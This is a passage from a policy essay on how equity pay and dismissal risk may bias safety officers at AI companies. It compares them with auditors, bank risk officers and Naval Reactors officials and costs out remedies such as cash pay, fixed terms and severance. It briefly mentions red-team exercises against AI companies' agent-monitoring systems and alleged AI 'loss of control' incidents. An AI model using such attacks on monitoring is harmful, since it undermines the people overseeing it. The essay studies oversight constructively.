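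*Corporate general counsel and financial reporting quality* (Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam, 2015) also found mixed results. Companies with highly paid general counsel had more aggressive accounts, including in the money they set aside for lawsuits, but were more likely to stay within the accounting rules. The lawyers appeared to tolerate stretching the rules but not breaking them. Maryland Smith Research (2022) describes a study with a more favourable result, in which companies with a general counsel in senior management were quicker to recognise bad news in their accounts, even though senior managers' pay usually rewards good news. Both studies looked at the lawyer's rank or total pay, so neither can isolate the effect of owning shares.

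An audit committee is a group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor. Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson, in *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements* (2008), compared 153 companies that had to correct their published accounts with 153 similar companies that did not. They found that both short-term and long-term stock options for committee members were associated with more corrections. They had expected this for short-term options, but had expected long-term options to be associated with fewer. The result counts against the idea that a distant payout is enough to make a checker careful. However, a company that is generous with options for directors may also be generous with options for executives, who have more direct control over the accounts.

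### The rules that auditors and banks adopted

Under US rules, nobody who works on a company's audit may own even one of its shares. The ban also covers the accounting firm, the people who supervise the audit, other partners in the lead partner's office, and their spouses and dependants. Before the SEC revised the rules in 2000, the ban covered every partner in the firm. Neither version relied on individual auditors to judge whether a small holding affected them.

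Accounting firms did not always obey the ban on auditors holding shares in their clients. In January 2000 the SEC published an investigation in which nearly half of the partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers reported breaking independence rules at least once, often through investments linked to clients. The firm's staff reported about 8,000 breaches in all. Even if everyone obeyed, it would be hard to measure how much the ban improves audits, because there would be no auditors with shares in their clients to use as a comparison.

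Auditors who cannot own a client's shares can still depend on its business. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, just over half of it for work other than the audit. Losing the client would have hurt the firm and the careers of the people who served it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner to hand over to someone else after five years. It also made audit committees, rather than executives, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. Members of those committees may not take consulting fees from the company, but they may still receive its shares and options for serving as directors.

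In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of regulators, central banks and finance ministries, published principles for bankers' pay. One was that banks should pay risk and compliance staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and well enough to match the importance of their role. EU law later made this binding. It requires banks to base these staff's pay on the goals of their own function, and requires the board's remuneration committee to oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers directly.

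Under these rules, a risk officer who checks the mortgage desk cannot get a bigger bonus for the desk having a good year. But she can own shares in the bank, and EU rules generally require larger banks to pay at least half of a senior control officer's bonus in shares or similar instruments. A big bank has many businesses, so one desk's profits may barely affect the value of her shares. At an AI company that earns most of its money from one family of models, the value of a safety officer's shares depends heavily on the models she checks.

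We know little about what the bank rules achieved on their own. Most of Ellul and Yerramilli's data comes from before 2009, so it supports the reasoning behind the rules but doesn't test their effects. Regulators also raised banks' capital requirements and introduced stress tests in the years that followed, and any of these changes could have made banks safer.

### How well the findings fit AI companies

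The bias that comes from taking a side should carry over to safety officers. It appeared even with imaginary clients and tiny payments, and a safety officer has a real employer and hears its reasons for a release every day. The bias may be weaker in someone who only tests models, because the advisers had to argue for their clients before they judged. An officer who assesses safeguards she helped design is in much the same position as those advisers.

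Equity probably has effects in the same direction at AI companies, but their size is unknown. The officer with a $6 million stake gains or loses $60,000 when the share price moves by 1%, and at Anthropic's offer price the average employee would gain or lose about $440,000. The difference that mattered among general counsel was around $22,000 when they were hired. Multiplying the lawyers' results by 20 would not give a reliable estimate, because someone who already has $44 million may care less about another $440,000 than a new recruit cares about $22,000.

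Personal responsibility kept the general counsel careful about compliance, but it works less well when mistakes rarely come to light. Suppose a safety officer approves four major releases a year for 20 years, and each has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of causing a serious accident. She would have about a one in three chance of ever seeing such an accident, so she could underestimate risks throughout her career and still retire with a perfect record. An auditor who approves false accounts risks being found out whenever the company runs short of cash.

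The encouraging results are the hardest to apply to AI. When a bank took fewer risks, its shareholders gained, and banks with strong risk controls earned higher stock returns for the risk they took. Similarly, a manager with restricted stock has a reason to expose a fraud early because it will eventually ruin the company whose shares she holds. In both cases, the checker protects the firm from harming itself. Shares give a safety officer much less reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on outsiders. A strong risk officer might still object, but the bank studies don't show whether her superiors would listen when caution would cost the company money and benefit only outsiders.

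## Naval Reactors: government pay, long tenure and careers outside the contractors

The US government pays the officials of Naval Reactors, who check the private firms that build the Navy's reactors and nuclear-powered ships, whereas auditors, risk officers and general counsel are paid by the companies they check. The law forbids these officials to rule on a firm's work while they hold a significant stake in the firm, and the firms have no vote on their promotion. Their office is therefore a useful test of what changes when a checker has few of the ties that an AI safety officer has to the company.

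### Who builds and who approves

BWX Technologies (BWXT) makes reactor components for the Navy and has announced a set of naval contracts worth $1.4 billion. Electric Boat, owned by General Dynamics, and Newport News Shipbuilding, owned by Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII), build the ships. Another contractor runs the government-owned laboratories that design the reactors. The laboratories have nearly 8,000 staff, according to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory. About 50,000 people work at the two private shipyards and the four Navy-owned yards that help maintain the fleet.

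Naval Reactors oversees all of this with a much smaller staff. NASA (2003), which studied the office to find ways to improve safety in its space programme, counted about 380 people at headquarters and 240 in field offices. Each laboratory had about 70 resident officials, and each shipyard had between six and 20. These figures are more than 20 years old. Storm Kauffman, then Naval Reactors' director of reactor safety, helped to verify the study, so it is a better guide to how the office intends to work than to how it performs when things go wrong.

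A contractor that wants to set a technical requirement must first send headquarters a formal recommendation. Every group of engineers whose work the requirement would affect reviews the recommendation, and the contractor has to resolve their comments. Once Naval Reactors issues the requirement, the contractor generally needs written approval to depart from it. Headquarters usually refuses such requests. If a requirement proves too narrow, the engineers prefer to rewrite it for everyone.

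Inspection also happens in layers. A shipyard first assesses its own work, and the resident officials check that assessment. A team from headquarters then inspects both the work and the yard's honesty about its weaknesses. The team is made up of the engineers responsible for the requirements, because Naval Reactors doesn't use professional auditors who lack technical training. These engineers know what to look for, but they may be slow to notice a flaw in a rule they wrote themselves. The office tries to prevent this by giving several groups overlapping duties. For example, a faulty valve would concern the group for that component, the group for fluid systems and the official in charge of the ship.

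Spadafora (2018), Electric Boat's director of radiological controls, described a week-long inspection of the shipyard in June of that year. Inspectors watched jobs in progress and interviewed employees. They criticised some weak areas but judged the work satisfactory and extended the company's authorisation to do nuclear work. His account comes from the company under inspection and doesn't identify the weaknesses, but it shows that the yard needed Naval Reactors' permission to continue nuclear work.

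Naval Reactors also limits what some contractors can gain by hurrying. NASA found that the firms running the laboratories and buying the main components received their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so a laboratory manager could not have increased the fee by cutting a test short. Shipbuilders' contracts, however, rewarded them for meeting cost and schedule targets, so a resident official at a shipyard was more likely to face a manager who would lose money from a delay.

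### The director's eight-year term

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the programme and ran it for 34 years. The Reagan administration forced him to retire after repeated clashes with Pentagon officials, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). On 1 February 1982 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which set out how the programme would work without him.

Under the order (Reagan Library, 1982), the director serves for eight years and must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The president must approve the appointment. A naval officer in the post is nominated for the rank of admiral, the same rank as the Navy's most senior commanders. The director runs the programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy and has direct access to both secretaries, who can end the director's term early only if they both agree.

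The secretary of the Navy may badly need a submarine that the director refuses to approve. But he cannot remove the director without the agreement of the secretary of energy, who has much less to gain from the submarine. The head of safety at an AI company has no comparable protection from the chief executive.

An executive order is normally a weak protection because any later president can revoke it. But in 1984 Congress provided that the order setting the eight-year term would stay in force until changed by law. In December 2025 it moved that provision, with the same wording, from Title 50 of the US Code to section 6102 of Title 10, which covers the armed forces. A president would therefore need Congress to act to abolish the eight-year term.

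The protection still has gaps. A president can dismiss both secretaries and could probably find replacements who would agree to remove a director. The order also covers only the director, so the engineers and resident officials who find most of the problems rely on ordinary military or civil service rules.

A director with a fixed eight-year term can still hope for promotion. Admiral John Richardson became director in 2012 but left after three years to become chief of naval operations, the Navy's most senior officer, according to a biography published by Constellation, an energy company. The president nominates the chief, so a director who wants the job has a reason to stay on good terms with an administration that wants more ships. Nothing suggests that this affected Richardson's decisions. But even if the government can't easily threaten a director, it can offer him a promotion before his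 term ends.

### Pay, pensions and financial interests

Published scales set most of these officials' pay. In 2026 the law caps an admiral's basic pay at about $228,000 a year, before housing and food allowances. The cap on the main civil service scale is about $197,000. The Navy also offers nuclear-trained officers bonuses for agreeing to serve longer, which can be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year. None of these payments depends on a contractor's share price.

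A naval officer's pension resembles unvested equity in that he normally loses all of it if he leaves before serving 20 years, although he may keep money in a separate savings plan. After 20 years, an officer who joined in 2018 or later would get 40% of his average basic pay over his three best-paid years, and most who joined earlier get 50%. Civilian engineers qualify for a pension after five years and normally keep what they have earned even if the government dismisses them.

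Pensions and bonuses can therefore make an official cautious about upsetting the Navy, but they give him no reason to protect a contractor, which cannot cancel or increase his pension.

Federal criminal law also bars officials from taking a substantial part in decisions that would affect their own financial interests, or those of their spouse or minor children. A deliberate breach can lead to five years in prison. The rules exempt diversified funds and small holdings in listed companies, and for many years the limit on those holdings was $15,000. If an inspector at Newport News inherited $50,000 of HII shares, she would have to sell enough to get under the limit or stay out of decisions that affected the company. A similar rule at AI companies would disqualify almost every safety officer from judging a release.

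The same law applies if an official is negotiating for a job. Once she starts talks with HII, she must stop working on matters that affect it, such as approving its welds. The law doesn't cover an inspector who only hopes that the company might hire her after she retires. Another law forbids outsiders to supplement an official's government salary, so a contractor cannot reward a helpful inspector with a monthly fee.

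### What a stop-work order costs an official

If a resident official sees contractor staff skip steps in a written procedure while operating a training reactor, she can order them to shut it down. Under the practice Naval Reactors described in 2003, the reactor cannot restart until the director himself agrees. The contractor must explain to him what went wrong and why its correction is good enough. Replacing the procedure may be enough if the staff had the wrong version, but if their work was generally poor, the contractor may have to retrain them and show that they are ready. The official can also stop a job over a more ordinary hazard, such as a risk of falling, without involving the director.

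The earlier formula for an AI safety officer's expected cost, C, also applies to this official. The table compares her with the AI officer who delays one release and with a naval officer five years short of his pension, which counts as the unvested part of his pay. The figures are again invented.

| | AI safety officer | Civilian official | Naval officer with 15 years' service |
|---|---|---|---|
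| Stake in the company checked, V | $6 million | $0 | $0 |
| Unvested equity or pension, U | $2.5 million | $0 | $1 million |
| A year's cash pay, W | $400,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Added chance of removal, p | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected loss on shares | $240,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Expected loss through removal | $277,500 | $18,000 | $118,000 |
| Total cost, C | $517,500 | $18,000 | $118,000 |

The civilian official risks less than a twentieth of what the AI officer risks. The naval officer risks much more than the civilian official because of his pension, but still less than a quarter of what the AI officer risks.

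A 10% chance of removal probably exaggerates the danger to both officials. Anyone who wanted to punish them for stopping work would have to do it while the director was considering whether they had been right. The Navy can also move an officer to another post without discharging him, in which case he would keep working towards his pension.

Like an AI officer paid only in cash, each official also expects to lose the same amount no matter how much the delay costs the company they check. The civilian official expects to lose $18,000 whether shutting down a job costs a shipyard $1 million or $100 million.

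An order to stop work can still be unpleasant to give. A resident official sees the contractor's staff every day, and some of them may have to work nights to make up for the delay. She also has to help the contractor succeed, because Naval Reactors is responsible for the result. Kauffman called this "walking the fine line" between working with a contractor and regulating it.

He also said such orders were very rare, because contractors usually stopped work themselves before an official had to step in. The power can therefore influence contractors even when nobody uses it, as OpenAI's unused threat to cancel vested equity influenced its staff. But outsiders can't easily tell whether orders are rare because contractors are careful or because officials are reluctant to issue them.

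### Recruitment and promotion

Naval Reactors recruits most of its engineers straight from university. In 2003, three senior officials and then the director interviewed each candidate for a headquarters post. Successful candidates committed to five years, usually as naval officers, and spent six months at the programme's reactor engineering school. After five years, the office offered the best of them a choice between staying as officers and becoming civil servants. NASA found that even the head of public communications had technical training.

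As a result, many officials have never worked for a contractor and have no former employer to protect. They also learn enough to argue with the contractors' specialists. Without that knowledge, an inspector would have to ask a shipyard's engineers whether a crack was dangerous, and she would depend on their judgement even if the government paid her.

Superiors at headquarters largely decide how far a civilian engineer advances. Boards of more senior officers recommend naval officers for promotion, using reports written by each candidate's superiors. Contractors can complain about an official, and their general managers spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks, but the heads of the field offices did too. The head of a field office often returned to headquarters to fill one of its top posts. An official with that prospect has more to gain from finding problems that matter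 to the director than from pleasing the shipyard.

The arrangement also gives an official a quick way to appeal, which Jan Leike did not have at OpenAI. About 25 section heads at headquarters reported directly to the director, generally with no more than two technical levels below them. Staff wore civilian clothes so that a very junior officer who understood materials could argue with a captain who did not. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director at the time, was suspicious when his staff told him that nobody disagreed about an issue.

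However, the officials depend heavily on Naval Reactors itself. Someone who joined at 22 and spent 20 years learning how to keep naval reactors safe would find few other employers who needed exactly those skills. She can safely contradict a shipyard because the director will probably support her, but disagreeing with the director means contradicting the person with the most influence over her career. Her superiors may welcome differing opinions in a meeting and still let them affect whom they promote.

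Civilian officials have some protection that AI staff lack. Federal law forbids retaliation against most civil servants who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, a threshold much like the one in the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. But much naval reactor work is secret, so an official often cannot take her concern to the press or an outside expert.

### Rickover's gifts from General Dynamics

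The programme's best-known ethics scandal involved its founder. In May 1985 the secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, formally censured Rickover for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, whose Electric Boat shipyard he had overseen. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Freezes Contracts at General Dynamics* (1985) reported that a Navy board had counted $67,628 of gifts given between 1961 and 1977. Lehman fined the company ten times that amount, the most the law allowed, and said that many of the gifts were "at the instigation of the admiral".

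A later 32-page Navy report raised the total to $68,703, according to Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover*. The report listed diamond earrings and a jade pendant, together worth $1,125, and $1,871 for cleaning the admiral's suits. Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep* reported that Lehman also had evidence of gifts from General Electric, Westinghouse and Newport News. All three were large Navy contractors, so the problem seems to have extended beyond one shipyard.

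Rickover replied in an eight-page letter that he had never considered the items personal gifts and that they had never influenced him. His behaviour partly supports him. Sawyer said in a *60 Minutes* interview that Rickover had "declared war" on General Dynamics before he retired and had accused it of trying to cheat the government, and she suggested that the company had wasted its money. The gifts averaged about $4,000 a year, a trivial amount for a company that did about $6 billion of business with the Pentagon in 1984.

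But Rickover, like the advisers in the experiments, may have underestimated his own bias, so his assurance is weak evidence. His quarrel with General Dynamics was largely about money, and he could have fought the company over its bills while still giving it the benefit of the doubt on a technical question. The published reports do not identify any reactor decision that the gifts changed, or show that anyone looked for one.

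Since Rickover asked for some of the gifts, the company may also have been afraid to refuse. An official who can stop a shipyard's work can abuse that power, and an AI company might reasonably worry about giving similar power to one safety officer. Rickover's long tenure and his friends in Congress made it hard for the Navy to discipline him, and the censure came more than three years after he retired. His independence from his superiors helped him insist on high standards, but it probably also helped him keep taking the gifts.

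### Retired directors on contractors' boards

Two of Rickover's successors later joined the boards of companies their office had overseen. Admiral Kirkland Donald ran Naval Reactors from November 2004 to November 2012. He joined HII's board five years later and has chaired it since April 2020, according to HII (2026). GovCon Wire reported that when he was appointed, the chairman at the time said Donald "knows our business, our customers and our culture". Richardson retired from the Navy in August 2019 and joined BWXT's board in December 2020, according to BWXT (2020).

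Other senior naval officers have made similar moves. Kevin McCoy became president of BWXT's government business in 2022. He had commanded the Naval Sea Systems Command, which includes Naval Reactors, but had never been director of Naval Reactors, and he worked for a Canadian shipbuilder before joining BWXT.

The law restricts what former officials may do for their new employers more than where they may work. A former official may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract or dispute she personally worked on. For two years, she also may not do so on matters she was responsible for in her last year in government. Senior officials face further limits, and since 2018 retired admirals of the top two ranks have had to wait two years before lobbying the Defense Department. Some officials who ran large procurements must wait a year before accepting pay from the contractor.

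These rules would not usually stop a former director from advising a shipyard privately or voting on its strategy. Richardson joined BWXT only 16 months after he retired, when he still could not lobby the Pentagon. He could lawfully serve on the board as long as he left the lobbying to others, and there is no sign that he broke the rules. Large listed companies commonly pay their directors partly in shares, so a former official can acquire the kind of stake the law would have made her sell while she was in office.

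Research on patent examiners and SEC lawyers suggests that the prospect of such a job might affect a serving director in two ways. A shipbuilder may reward strictness by hiring someone whose high standards reassure the Navy, or it may prefer someone who caused it little trouble. Donald's five-year wait makes a direct exchange unlikely, and two appointments are too few to reveal a pattern. We would learn more by following all the resident officials who left over a 20-year period and comparing how strictly they had treated the firms that later hired them. No such study seems to exist, and much of the evidence it would need is secret.

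For a mid-career engineer, the gap between government and contractor pay may matter more than the distant prospect of a board seat. A contractor can offer her more than the civil service cap allows. Government employment removes the contractor's influence over her current salary, but the lower pay may make its future offers more tempting. A good pension reduces that temptation until she qualifies for it. After that, she can collect the pension while earning a contractor's salary.

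### Pressure to deliver ships

Naval Reactors is responsible for providing the Navy with effective nuclear propulsion and for keeping it safe and reliable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors but not the Navy's, so the office that must make the reactors work also decides whether they are safe enough. OpenAI's chief research officer has a similar pair of duties.

The programme's first prototype reactor, which started up in the 1950s, had so many automatic safety devices that it kept shutting itself down, so Rickover had some of them disabled. This was probably sensible, because a reactor that shuts down at the wrong moment can leave a submarine without power deep underwater. But he made the decision as the person responsible for producing a working submarine, and an AI executive could use much the same reasoning to remove a test that often delayed releases.

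The pressure to produce continues today. BWXT gave McCoy a new job as chief nuclear officer to help the government speed up production of two classes of submarine. At Naval Reactors' headquarters, project managers track unanswered questions and push their colleagues to meet deadlines. In 2003 Thomas Beckett, then deputy director, acknowledged that officials had to balance productivity against safety and were subject to demands to do more with less.

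When the Navy needs an answer urgently, the office often responds with a temporary restriction. Earlier in 2003, engineers had discovered a possible fault in an electrical circuit. They worked for about 36 hours, limited how crews could operate the affected equipment and then developed a permanent repair. Ships could keep operating while the engineers learned more. The officer with the four bad test runs might want the same option, such as releasing the model to a few customers without giving it access to login credentials. She would still need to know that the restriction worked, and customers can use a model in ways its developer did not foresee.

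According to NASA, Naval Reactors had accumulated more than 5,400 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident by 2003. Government pay and long tenure may have contributed to this record, but we cannot separate their effects from those of cautious designs, strict training and a director who controlled almost every part of the programme. The Navy also suffers much of the harm from its own mistakes. If a reactor fails, the Navy may lose a ship and its crew, and foreign governments may close their ports to the rest of the fleet, so even officials who care mainly about keeping ships at sea have a strong reason to prevent accidents.

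### Where the comparison fails

Naval Reactors checks contractors from outside, so an official who offends a shipyard still works for an office that doesn't belong to the shipyard or need its approval. An AI safety officer works for the company that makes the model, under the same chief executive as the product team she may offend. Moving her onto a government salary scale would not change this if the chief executive could still dismiss her.

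The government is also the customer. It pays for the ships, owns the laboratories and can refuse poor work. A shipyard that ignored a stop-work order would be defying practically the only buyer of its nuclear-powered ships. AI companies sell to millions of people and businesses, so a government department could rarely delay a model's release by declining to buy it and would need a legal power to force a delay.

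Competition also affects the two industries differently. Electric Boat and Newport News cannot win business from each other by testing a submarine less, because Naval Reactors sets the requirements for both. An AI safety officer who delays a release may see a rival's model reach the public first. The Navy competes with other countries' navies, but a shipyard that delays a submarine by three weeks doesn't lose sales to a Chinese one.

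Officials at Naval Reactors can also compare most of what they see with a written requirement based on decades of experience. If a weld must be a certain thickness, an inspector can measure it, and the shipyard can do little to dispute the result. The AI officer has no comparable standard for deciding whether four bad runs in 200 are acceptable. She has to rely more on judgement, so her own interests can influence the decision more easily. This reliance on judgement also makes it harder for an outside official to overrule a company that understands its model better.

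Finally, Naval Reactors had decades to build its own supply of experts, in a field where the government controlled most of the work. Much of the expertise in the most advanced AI models is inside the companies that build them. An agency that offered an evaluator $197,000 would compete with employers whose typical staff member may hold shares worth millions. It might still attract people who care about public service, or young engineers who want unusual responsibility, as Naval Reactors does. But it would have to train them on the companies' models, which it could do only if the companies agreed or the law required them to provide access.

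## Changing how safety officers are paid, appointed and removed

AI companies could copy some of Naval Reactors' protections without a new law or agency. A board could stop paying safety officers in shares, guarantee them a fixed term, or give access to evaluators employed by other organizations. Each change addresses a different way that safety officers depend on the company, so adopting only one would leave much of the pressure on them in place.

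### Matched cash pay

Matched cash pay replaces a safety officer's equity with cash of about the same expected value. The officer in the worked example receives $400,000 a year in cash and about $1.25 million in shares. Shares can collapse, and she can't sell them freely, so she might be just as happy with $1 million in cash instead. Her pay would then be $1.4 million a year.

If she recommended a delay, her expected cost would be $140,000, all of it from a 10% chance of being dismissed and losing a year's pay. The same recommendation cost her $517,500 when she held shares.

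A company that pays its safety officer in cash instead of equity has to set the amount in advance. If it raised her pay whenever the share price rose, she would have the same incentive as if she held shares. But a fixed amount could leave her far behind her colleagues. An early Anthropic recruit who had taken cash instead of options would have missed a roughly 160-fold rise, from 52 cents a share to the $83 offer price. The company could reset her pay every three or four years based on what other employers offered for similar work. Her income would still depend on how well the AI industry did, but delaying one release would hardly affect it.

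A company with 100 safety officers on these terms would pay them an extra $100 million a year in cash and $125 million less in shares. OpenAI spent about 70 times that much cash in August 2026, when it bought $7 billion of shares from its current and former staff. Covering all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would be a serious expense, at $5.3 billion a year on the same assumptions.

Existing staff are a harder problem. By the earlier rough estimate, Anthropic's employees would have forfeited about $25 million each by leaving at the time of the listing. Buying out the unvested equity of 100 average employees would cost about $2.5 billion. The company would get back shares of the same value, but it would need the cash. Starting with new recruits would be much cheaper, but the longest-serving officers, who often have the most influence, would keep their shares for years.

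Critics of cash pay worry that it would isolate safety staff from their colleagues. A company could put its security, legal and internal audit staff on the same terms, so that cash pay was tied to checking work rather than to membership of a safety faction. Some resentment would probably remain, because a delay could cost colleagues who hold equity money but would not cost the officer any. This is a real drawback, but a company can manage resentment more easily than a test result that an officer has persuaded herself not to report.

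Paying officers in cash would also deter some good researchers, because a salary offers no chance of a 160-fold gain. A 25% premium for 100 officers would cost another $35 million a year and would keep some of these researchers. The hardest to keep would be those most confident that the company's shares will rise sharply, and a team that looks for dangerous faults can probably do without a few of them.

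Any AI company could offer its next safety officer matched cash pay instead of equity. But her superior would still control her salary, staff and computing power, and she might still judge a release too leniently out of loyalty to the company's mission.

### Selling shares on appointment

Some safety officers come from other teams in the same company and already own its shares. The company could require them to sell their vested shares on appointment. If the officer in the example sold her $3.5 million of vested shares and kept the $2.5 million that had not vested, her expected cost of recommending a delay would fall only from $517,500 to $377,500. She would still lose the unvested shares if she were dismissed. The company could also convert the unvested shares into a fixed sum of cash, payable on the same dates. She would then have no financial stake in the share price, and the expected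 cost would fall to $290,000, but she would still lose the cash if the company dismissed her.

A private company would have to find a buyer or buy the shares itself. The officer would also owe tax earlier than she had planned. If the tax were a third of the proceeds, she would pay nearly $1.2 million at once. US government officials who have to sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can often postpone the tax by reinvesting the proceeds in government bonds or diversified funds. Company employees can't, so an employer might have to compensate them.

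An officer at a listed company should sell her shares in it before she gains access to unpublished test results. The rule should also cover shares in competitors, since an officer who owned part of a rival could profit by delaying her employer's release.

Founders would find such a rule hardest to accept. By November 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was once again Sam McCandlish, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Putting his founder's stake of nearly $20 billion in a trust would not help until the trustee sold the shares, because he would know what the trust held. The company could more easily let the founders keep their shares and give the final decision on a release to someone who owns none.

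### Shares locked for many years

A company that wants safety officers to keep some equity could forbid them to sell it for, say, five years. Suppose a three-week delay lowers the share price by 5% today but by only 1% after five years. In the worked example, the delay also saves an average of 1% of the company's value by averting an accident. That offsets the remaining loss, so an officer who can't sell for five years would expect to lose nothing on her shares by recommending the delay. She would also have more to fear from a fault that stayed hidden for three years, because she couldn't sell before it came to light.

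However, a lock would do little about larger decisions or about harm that falls only on outsiders. If the company left the race, its value would still be 60% lower five years later. The study of audit committees also gives some reason to doubt that a distant payout makes people careful.

Locking up an officer's shares could even make her less independent. She couldn't sell them to build the savings she would need to resign, and at a private company she would depend on her employer's goodwill for longer. The company could address that dependence by having an outside trustee hold the shares and release them on a fixed date, whatever she had said in the meantime. But if the company were still private then, she might have no one to sell them to.

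### Bonuses for safety results

A company could instead pay a safety officer a bonus when its models turn out to be safe, but this would mostly reward luck because serious accidents are rare. At the invented rate used earlier, four releases a year with a 0.5% chance of a serious accident each, she would have about a 94% chance of going three years without one. The bonus would also give her a reason to classify a borderline incident as minor.

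A participant in the 2024 debate about cash and equity suggested paying evaluators nothing until they were proved right, and then awarding them a huge prize. Another replied that only people with other income could afford to do the work, and that anyone who seems to work for nothing is probably receiving something from somebody else. It is also hard to prove that a warning was right if the company repairs the fault, because the accident then never happens.

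Deliberate attacks give a better measure, because the people who carry them out know what the safety team should have caught. METR's *Updates* describes two such exercises. In one, an employee of the nonprofit spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In the other, one person each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. A company could base a small bonus on how many planted faults its safety team detects. This would reward thorough testing, but it would not help an officer who has to tell her superior about a real fault.

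### Fixed terms and removal by independent directors

An officer paid in cash still has to fear dismissal. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposed that AI companies protect their safety teams the way US law has traditionally protected bodies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. The Fed also funds itself with interest on the government securities it owns, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money.

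Caputo applied this to OpenAI as it was organised in October 2024. Its Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to senior leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group after consulting the board, the group's membership changed every year, and the written framework did not protect anyone from removal. If the team found a risk and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The directors who were supposed to keep the chief executive in check therefore received the team's findings through people he had chosen.

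He proposed that the board ratify appointments, that the company not be free to remove the people in these posts at will, and that a separate fund pay for their work even if the company stopped growing. The fund may be the most useful of these changes. Jan Leike kept his job at OpenAI until he resigned, but he couldn't get the computing power his team needed. A fund that covered chips as well as salaries would have protected both his job and his team's computing power.

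A safety officer's fixed term should be long enough to outlast a dispute but short enough to suit a young industry. Naval Reactors' eight-year term would be longer than Anthropic's five-year history, so four years seems more practical. The term should not be renewable, because an officer who wanted a second one would have a reason to please whoever awarded it.

The main danger of making a safety officer hard to remove is that the company has to keep someone who is incompetent or objects to everything. Directors could still remove an officer for serious misconduct or persistent failure to do the job. They could also overrule her advice and leave her in post, so the company could release a model over her objection without punishing her for objecting.

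Suppose that letting independent directors decide whether to remove a safety officer cut the added chance of her losing her job for recommending a delay from 10% to 2%. If she still held shares, recommending a delay would have an expected cost to her of $295,500, mostly from the fall in the share price. If she were paid a matched amount in cash instead, the expected cost would be $28,000.

These figures apply only if the directors are willing to resist the chief executive. Several OpenAI directors have business ties to the company, and when its board removed Sam Altman in 2023, he returned within a week. Anthropic could give its financially disinterested Long-Term Benefit Trust a vote on appointing and removing the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind would have to rely on independent directors of its parent company, Alphabet.

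A board can also repeal a policy it has adopted. Writing the protection into the officer's own contract would be safer, because the company would need her consent to change it and she could sue if the company broke it. A regulator could make the protection stronger still. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company had a culture of putting growth ahead of safety, and said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A settlement could require protected safety posts, though nobody has publicly proposed this.

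Caputo acknowledged that protected safety teams would slow decisions and use money that could go towards beneficial products. US courts had also been turning against independent agencies, partly because such agencies obstruct an elected president. He thought this argument was weaker when applied to a company, whose pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good. But he wrote that government oversight would still be necessary alongside internal bodies.

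### Guaranteed severance

A company could also keep the power to dismiss a safety officer but promise to pay her if it does. If the officer on matched cash pay received a year's salary on removal, the expected cost to her of recommending a delay would fall from $140,000 to nothing. But with two years' salary, she would be $1.4 million better off if the company dismissed her. A 10% chance of that is worth $140,000, which would give her a reason to provoke a dispute with the company.

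The table applies the main remedies to the same invented officer. "Full severance" means if the company removes her, she receives a year's cash pay and keeps her unvested shares.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of delaying one release | Expected cost of leaving the race |
|---|---|---|
| Present pay | $517,500 | $3,680,000 |
| Sale of vested shares only | $377,500 | $1,615,000 |
| Present pay, chance of removal cut to 2% | $295,500 | $3,568,000 |
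| Sale of vested shares, unvested shares converted into cash | $290,000 | $290,000 |
| Present pay with full severance | $240,000 | $3,540,000 |
| Matched cash pay | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Matched cash pay with a year's severance | $0 | $0 |

If an officer keeps her shares, job protection noticeably lowers her cost of delaying one release but barely lowers her cost of leaving the race. Changing how the company pays her has a much larger effect on the decision to leave the race.

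The zeros leave out harms that the formula can't measure, such as angry colleagues, a damaged reputation and the loss of access to the model that worried her. Severance that is paid only on dismissal also doesn't help an officer whose superior takes away her staff until she resigns. Executives' contracts often treat a serious cut in duties as a dismissal, and a safety officer's contract could do the same for cuts to her team or computing budget.

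Unlike Anthropic's old severance agreements, the company's would need to pay the officer without requiring a promise of silence in return. Someone other than the chief executive would also need to decide whether an officer has lost her right to severance through misconduct. If a company judged accusations of leaking itself, as OpenAI did with the three researchers it dismissed, it could avoid paying almost anyone. An outside arbitrator would be a better judge, provided the hearing didn't stop the officer from speaking about the danger itself.

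A company would have to set aside $140 million to guarantee 100 officers a year's pay each. If it removed five officers a year, it would spend $7 million of that a year. Few protections are as cheap, and a company could offer this one as soon as its lawyers had drafted the contract.

### Evaluators with another employer

An evaluator who works inside an AI company but is employed by a different organization does not depend on that company's chief executive for promotion. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of such "embedded" evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

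Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That averages $200 million a year each, twice the extra cash needed to give 100 safety officers matched pay.

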